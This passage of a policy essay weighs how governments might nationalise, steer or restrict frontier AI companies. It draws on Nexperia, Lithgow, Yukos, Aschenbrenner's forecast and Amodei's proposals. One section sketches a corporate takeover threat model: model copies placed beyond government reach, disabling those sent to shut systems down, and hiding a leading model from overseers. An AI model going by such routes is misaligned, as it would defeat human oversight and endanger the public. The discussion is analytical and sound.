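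In early November 2026 Wingtech said that the court-appointed officials running Nexperia had proposed a plan called "Two Circles". Under it, Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else, which outside investors would control. Wingtech called the plan expropriation. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company, although they are asking investors about both majority and minority stakes.

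On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to let that search go ahead and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. It also told Wingtech to withdraw two claims from the Dongguan lawsuit, including a demand for all of Nexperia's shares free of charge. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China. If outside investors take a majority stake against Wingtech's wishes, it will be much harder to argue that the owner has lost only its voting rights.

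A government could quickly and cheaply use the method the Dutch used on Nexperia against an AI company with foreign owners. But the Dutch authorities could not control Nexperia's plants in China. The company's European and Chinese operations also depended on each other, because the European plants made the wafers and the Chinese plants turned them into finished chips. By contrast, if an AI company with data centres in two countries split in the same way, each half might have a complete copy of the model.

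### Britain and the price of nationalisation

Britain's Parliament can nationalise an industry with an ordinary law, which British courts cannot strike down. In 1977 a Labour government took over most of the country's aircraft and shipbuilding companies. It based the price on the average value of their shares in the six months to 28 February 1974, the day of an election after which Labour took office. For unlisted companies, the parties had to estimate what the shares would have been worth on the stock exchange. The owners received nothing for later growth, and consumer prices rose by more than 70% between that date and the takeover.

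Sir William Lithgow, a shipbuilder, and several companies complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. They relied on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. To take property under that article, a government has to satisfy three conditions:

1. The taking has a clear basis in law.
2. It serves the public interest. Judges accept the legislature's view of this unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation".
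3. It strikes a fair balance between the public's needs and the owner's rights. The government must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but it can pay less than the full market price when it is pursuing economic reform or social justice.

The owners lost in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986). The court held that a government nationalising a whole industry needs even more latitude than one buying land for a road. It thought the early valuation date was reasonable because share prices after the election might have reflected the threat of nationalisation. It also let Britain pay no premium for a controlling stake, which would matter to anyone who held something like Anthropic's Class F share.

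The same formula would severely underpay the owners of an AI company. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, about 4% of the $1.4 trillion valuation it sought in its share offering about twenty months later. A Strasbourg judge would probably not accept 4% as reasonably related to the company's value. A government that chose a valuation date only a few months before the taking would have a much better chance of defending the compensation, even if the price had doubled since.

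The court has also allowed a government to pay nothing. Britain nationalised Northern Rock, a failing bank, in 2008 and valued its shares as if the government had withdrawn its support. The shareholders got nothing, and in 2012 the court rejected their complaint. As in the AIG case, the owners could not claim compensation for value that the government's rescue had created.

### How China steers its technology companies

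Since about 2020, Chinese state investors have bought stakes of around 1% in subsidiaries of several internet companies. The best-known example is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In 2021 an investor backed by China's internet regulator and other state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. TikTok has said that the subsidiary needed the arrangement to get a licence to carry news in China, and that the arrangement does not affect TikTok.

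An ordinary 1% shareholder has almost no power, so the board seat matters more than the shares. These stakes resemble the American government's golden share in U.S. Steel, but Chinese officials also have many other ways to influence a company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists several, including model registration, data rules, Communist Party channels and the allocation of computing power. It argues that Beijing has less reason to seize an AI company because it can already steer one, and that a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. jhallard makes a similar argument about American labs, although Chinese officials can do more to stop people from leaving.

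China applied that power to Manus, a company that makes AI agents and has its headquarters in Singapore. Its founders started it in China and moved the headquarters in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal in January 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, China's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. The government decided who could own the company without taking any of it for itself.

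China's constitution has protected private property since 2004 and promises compensation if the state takes it. A 2019 law makes a similar promise to foreign investors, and a 2025 law reaffirmed private business's place in the economy. These rights are useful in a dispute with a business partner, and sometimes against a local official. They are much weaker against the national leadership, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional.

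In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they halted Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of the company without the government taking his shares. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to sue the US government for retaliation and won in one court.

### What a treaty can give a foreign investor

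Foreign owners can sometimes also rely on an investment treaty. More than 2,000 are in force, and many let an investor from one country take the other country's government to international arbitration. Under these treaties, a government may normally expropriate a protected investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, under fair procedures and in return for prompt payment of its market value.

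Most treaties also cover indirect expropriation, in which the investor keeps title to the property but loses nearly all its benefits. The 2012 US model investment treaty requires arbitrators to weigh the same three factors that American judges weigh under *Penn Central*. It also provides that ordinary rules protecting public health, safety or the environment are rarely expropriation, so a general ban on dangerous AI models would be hard to challenge.

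China and the Netherlands have a treaty of this kind. Wingtech could argue that the Dutch state left it owning shares in Nexperia without the power to vote them or run the company. The Netherlands would answer that Wingtech still owns the shares, that the loss of votes is temporary and that independent judges imposed it at the request of Nexperia's own directors. Wingtech's claim would be stronger if the court's measures lasted for years or ended in a forced sale.

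A treaty may also contain a national-security exception. Some newer exceptions let a government take whatever measures it "considers necessary", so arbitrators can review little beyond whether it acted in good faith. Under older wording, arbitrators may decide for themselves whether a measure was necessary. India cancelled a company's rights to satellite frequencies in 2011, saying it needed them for defence and other public uses. In 2016 a tribunal accepted the security argument for the 60% of the spectrum that India had reserved for the military, but held that India had expropriated the rest. A government that seized a data centre and used only part of it for defence might get a similar result.

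Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so they don't help an American company against its own government. They might help some of the company's foreign shareholders. For example, Singapore's state investment fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and the trade agreement between the United States and Singapore allows investors from one country to bring claims against the other's government. But the US government would presumably invoke national security, and a successful claim would get GIC money without restoring anyone's control over Claude.

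### The Yukos award

Winning an award against a government is much easier than collecting it if the government refuses to pay. Yukos was Russia's largest oil company when the authorities sent it enormous tax bills and, in 2004, auctioned its main production business. An unknown company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. Yukos then went bankrupt.

Yukos's majority shareholders brought a case against Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had used taxes as a pretext to bankrupt the company and take its assets. It awarded the shareholders about $50 billion, after reducing the damages by a quarter because Yukos had abused Russia's low-tax regions.

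Russia asked Dutch courts to cancel the awards, arguing that it had signed the treaty but never ratified it. A district court cancelled them in 2016, but an appeals court restored them in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge on 17 October 2025. By then, interest had raised the total to more than $65 billion, and Russia had paid none of it.

The shareholders can now ask courts in other countries to seize Russian state property, but this is slow because embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves are usually immune. In 2014, the European Court of Human Rights also ordered Russia to pay Yukos's shareholders nearly €1.9 billion, but Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country did not have to comply.

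A government that depends on foreign lenders and trade has more reason to pay than Russia did. But the courts took 11 years just to reach a final ruling on whether the Yukos awards were valid, and an AI company's technology would be obsolete long before then.

### Whether an AI company could move away

An AI company would gain little by moving only its legal home to a country with better protection against seizure. An American company with a new foreign parent would still have offices, staff and rented data centres in the United States, and the US government could seize or restrict all of them.

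Moving the technology itself would be harder. The weights can cross a border in hours, but the company would also need enough chips and electricity abroad to train the next model. The Commerce Department requires licences to send advanced AI chips, including many made abroad with American technology, to China and several other countries. In January 2025 it adopted a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It abandoned the rule that May, but its restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggest that it could quickly impose a similar one.

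A company that moved abroad could also lose researchers, who carry much of the know-how and may not want to move their families. Any who helped to break an export rule could go to prison. If the company depended on American buyers, it could still lose them by order of the American government, as Nexperia nearly did while based in the Netherlands.

An attempt to leave might also provoke the intervention it was meant to avoid. Karremans acted because he believed Nexperia's chief executive was moving production and knowledge out of Europe. China blocked the sale of Manus after the company had already left for Singapore. A frontier AI company could hardly move billions of dollars' worth of computing abroad without officials noticing, and they could stop the transfer long before it was complete.

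Investors can move their shares more easily than the company can move its data centres. They can hold the shares through a company in a country with a good investment treaty, but they have to arrange this before they can foresee a dispute. Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a Hong Kong company in 2011, after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and then sued under Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse, because the company could already foresee the dispute when it reorganised.

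Moving would work best for a young company that no government yet considers important. It would still need a country with enough electricity, chips and skilled people to train a leading model, and that country's government could later want control too.

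## Whether governments will leave AI with the companies that build it

The leading American AI companies will probably stay under US jurisdiction. Officials already have some powers over them, and Congress could create more. Whether the government uses those powers depends on how alarmed officials become and on whether an AI company would be worth much to them after a takeover.

### The forecast of a government project

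In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be in charge of developing the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He made the argument in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His rough timetable was:

- 2025 or 2026: AI makes shocking advances and earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year.
- 2026 or 2027: officials in Washington become frightened and ask whether the country needs a new Manhattan Project.
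- Late 2026 to 2028: the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.
- 2028 or 2029: AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly.
- 2030: the project produces superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

Aschenbrenner thought that only a government could protect model weights from Chinese spies, and that this alone was probably reason enough for a state project. He also argued that companies racing each other would neglect safety, and that an elected government should have authority over something so useful in war. He thought the companies could do this work without being owned by the state, perhaps under contract to the Pentagon, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

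By December 2026 the technical part of this forecast had held up well. Aschenbrenner had expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that could hack critical systems on its own. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet.

The political part was behind schedule. No companies had merged, and no researchers had moved to a secure site. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

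Some US policy moves have gone in Aschenbrenner's direction. A congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). (AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn included the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", according to the Cairo Review. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

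Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, and he expected the government to act late and clumsily. The US government set up a uranium committee in 1939 but did not start a full-scale bomb project until December 1941. The lack of a national AI project in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that there won't be one in 2028.

### Control by degrees

The main rival forecast is soft nationalisation, in which governments influence AI companies through rules, contracts and board seats. Its supporters point out that AI has far more private money, staff and customers than atomic research had in the 1940s. They argue that officials could get most of what they want this way, without the expense and disruption of buying whole companies.

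In June 2026 The Cairo Review described how this might happen in stages. VandeHei (2026) later provided some of the best evidence on the second stage. He reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows.

| Stage | What officials would do | What had happened by early December 2026 |
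|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test models and require reports about them | Companies were giving federal evaluators access voluntarily, and a June executive order set up a 30-day channel for doing so before a release |
| Permission | Decide which models companies may release, and to whom | The Commerce Department had restricted two Anthropic models, and the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several others |
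| Integration | Build the companies into defence and intelligence work | The NSA was using Mythos, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, while the Pentagon was excluding the company |
| Ownership | Take over a company if milder methods fail or a crisis occurs | The government had taken over no frontier AI company |

The forecast fits these events fairly well, particularly at the second stage. VandeHei called the NSA's reviews "like a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, companies have lost some control over releases without a new statute or a court case, and they would find it hard to challenge unpublished rules.

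The US government seems to have improvised its June restrictions on Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review says the cloud business of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, reportedly warned officials about a way around the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5. Several agencies then apparently worked out a response with the White House as they went along. The dispute ended without settling who has the authority to hold back a model.

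But officials have also given up control. Trump rescinded President Biden's reporting order, and the June 2026 order rejected licensing. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on two television programmes that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*).

The forecast of soft nationalisation is also hard to disprove, because almost any new rule can count as a step towards it. The evidence for it would be stronger if officials could make a company do something it had refused to do. So far they have been better at stopping a company than at directing one. They failed in February to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, but in June they got it to take two models offline.

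The Cairo Review named four events that could lead Washington to intervene further: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the companies' models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos arguably crossed such a threshold, and the government responded by examining models and using them itself.

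### Why an AI company is harder to take over than a steelworks

When President Truman seized the steel mills, the same managers kept making the same steel. An AI company is similar in some ways, since it uses huge amounts of equipment and electricity to turn raw material into something other industries need. But a steel mill is still useful if it makes the same product as last year, whereas an AI company has to produce a better model every few months, and jhallard argues that coercion would damage its ability to do that.

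In this account, three things help a leading company stay ahead. Its users generate data for training the next model. Its revenue persuades investors to pay for more chips. Its own coding models speed up its programmers, and jhallard notes that staff at xAI were using Claude to write software until Anthropic cut them off. All three can also work in reverse. In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude for military use, and the company declines like this:

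1. Employees who dislike the work put in less effort, and the new version takes twice as long as it should.
2. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and reorganising their teams slows down everyone else.
3. Investors begin to worry that the government will take the technology. The company has trouble raising money but still has to pay for its computing.
4. The government guarantees the company's debts and gets board seats in return. Security clearances then divide the staff.
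5. Customers and more employees leave, so the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

Anthropic has so far avoided the third step, since its share offering went ahead in November 2026. This is only a partial test, because the government had not taken any of its technology.

The evidence on staff is better. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but according to jhallard, Meta had not caught up with the top American labs as of early 2026. If a rich company cannot reliably build a leading team by hiring willing researchers, a government department would probably do worse with staff who did not want to work there.

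Foreign customers also give the companies some protection from intervention. The Cairo Review warned that if Washington can interrupt access to American models without explanation, governments and businesses abroad have a reason to use open Chinese models instead. A president who wants the world to run on American AI would make that less likely with each intervention.

The companies also have political influence, although its effect is hard to separate from other reasons for leaving them alone. Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development partly because of competition with China, which many politicians worry about without any lobbying. The companies also do not always want the same thing. Anthropic, for example, has spent much of 2026 asking for regulation. Political support may not last, since Johnson's party loses control of the House in January 2027.

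Officials who rely on a product have their own reasons to keep its supplier operating. The NSA, for example, reportedly used Mythos while the administration was fighting Anthropic in court. But dependence can also make a takeover more attractive, because a general who needs a model every day will want a guarantee that nobody can withdraw it.

The staff's bargaining power may shrink as AI does more of the research. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives supervise mostly automated work. The second is much easier to control, because a government can replace a chief executive or threaten one with prosecution. Officials might therefore do best to wait, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience", perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run. But a president who expects to leave office in two years has little reason to let a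 successor carry out the takeover.

### Whether a company could become too powerful to seize

Waiting would be a mistake if a company could become stronger than the government. Aschenbrenner thought it "quite plausible" that the chief executive of a private lab developing superintelligence could gain the power to overthrow the US government. The chief executive would not need the employees' help, he added, because AI would by then be doing most of their jobs.

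This assumes, first, a large and lasting lead. According to jhallard, the top labs were overtaking one another within weeks in early 2026, and Chinese labs were about seven months behind. But a model that could improve itself might widen the gap quickly, as Aschenbrenner expected. He thought even a few months' lead could decide a war.

The company would then have to turn its lead into force before anyone stopped it. Its models run in large data centers that officials can find, and the government could cut off their electricity. To survive that, the company would need copies of its models where the government couldn't reach them, or a way to disable the people sent to shut them down.

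The company would also have to keep its best model secret from a government that already uses and tests its other models. The plan would depend on the model cooperating, and its developers could not be sure that it would.

No company appears close to meeting all these conditions. If one did, the legal powers described in earlier sections would be useless against it, so a government that believed Aschenbrenner would have to act before it was certain. This may be the best argument for early intervention, but a government could use it to justify seizing almost any successful AI company.

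A more likely danger is that hospitals, banks and the armed forces come to rely so heavily on one company's models that nobody dares switch them off. That would protect the company from being shut down, but a government could still take over its management. When the Post Office took over the telephones in 1918, it kept them running with most of the same staff.

### The request to pause cryptography research

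In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had apparently asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, then limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

According to VandeHei, the companies had been talking to the administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei wrote that the administration asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company agreed.

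Anthropic (2026) responded publicly on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they would not publish their methods. The statement did not announce a pause or mention a request for one, but it argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a response to such a request.

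Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two news organisations had separately reported a request, so there probably was one, though officials may have meant it as a suggestion to be careful and companies may have taken it as an instruction because it came from an intelligence agency.

The government would have had trouble ordering a pause. The secrecy orders covered earlier apply to patent applications, and the DPA mainly lets the government make companies supply things. Export rules might have kept the findings from foreigners, but it isn't clear they would have stopped American researchers from continuing. Officials therefore needed the companies' cooperation, and they seem to have got much of it.

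That supports the forecast of gradual control, since the companies agreed to keep the findings secret and consulted officials on what to disclose. But the government learned about the weaknesses only because the companies chose to report them, and an agency that depends on voluntary reports has a reason not to antagonise the companies that make them.

### Amodei's proposal to let the government block training

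Anthropic has asked for the government to have more formal power. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

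By November Amodei wanted the power to cover training as well as release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A "speed limit" stops AI from improving itself without a break. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
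- The government can control the pace of frontier development, which includes blocking training that it considers too risky.

According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

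Under this plan, private shareholders would still own the companies and executives would still run them. But officials could veto the decision that matters most to an AI company's future, and they probably would not have to pay for that power.

The proposal met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Saunders reports that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told him to go ahead and stop pretending he needed permission.

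Sacks had a point that Anthropic could slow down by itself, but a company that does so may lose its place to a rival. Amodei wants a law that applies to all the companies.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious of Amodei but drew a different conclusion. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and thought this was a reason not to let the industry police itself.

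Anthropic also has reason to worry about its own proposal, because the officials who could block a risky training run might belong to the same administration that a judge found had retaliated against the company for its speech. Officials could use safety as a pretext for punishing a critic unless the law made them give reasons and let a company go quickly to court. Anthropic's June framework does warn against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

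### Whether the public should take control

People who want the state to take charge of AI usually start by arguing for accountability. Aschenbrenner compared private control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He preferred centuries-old institutions, including elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, to the governance structures that AI companies design for themselves. He wrote that those structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

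*America's Superintelligence Project* puts more weight on espionage. It claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, leaving AI with the companies already means sharing it with China, though the government could help the companies improve their security without taking them over. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public shareholdings rests on a third argument, that the public should get a share of the profits and a say in how the companies behave.

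In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes government ownership of AI companies. He objects almost as strongly to government shareholdings, which he considers a soft form of nationalisation. He argues that people find out which ideas work through competition, and that if the government part-owned AI companies, officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

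The telephone takeover of 1918 gives Thierer's argument some support, since the Post Office raised prices and approved dozens of mergers. But his argument is more persuasive about ordinary products than about weapons. The United States does not let companies compete to sell atomic bombs to the public, and if a model were anywhere near that dangerous, faster innovation would not obviously be a benefit. Thierer would presumably answer that general rules could deal with such a model, but they could do so only if Congress wrote them in time.

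Aschenbrenner feared that a chief executive could seize power without employees because AI would be doing their work. A government project would also create this danger, because a president in charge of the same system would not need many people either. Generals can refuse an illegal order, but their refusal is little protection if software carries out the order. AI can also do the work of mass surveillance, which once required thousands of officials, any of whom might have objected or told a reporter.

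Supporters of a national project have suggested some safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the project keep checking whether it is on course to control systems smarter than humans, remain able to abandon rapid development, and plan early for what should follow. The ability to abandon rapid development would be hard to preserve in a project that Congress had created to beat China. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the project's leaders and that Congress know about the project, unlike the Manhattan Project, which officials hid even from the vice president. He also expected private companies to develop civilian uses after the most dangerous period.

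Those measures would make a project more careful and less secret, but the president would still command it. Under Amodei's plan, the company would own its models, but the government could stop it from training new ones. This would give each side a way to check the other. The arrangement would work badly if the two became close partners, and secret reviews of unreleased models would make that hard for outsiders to detect.
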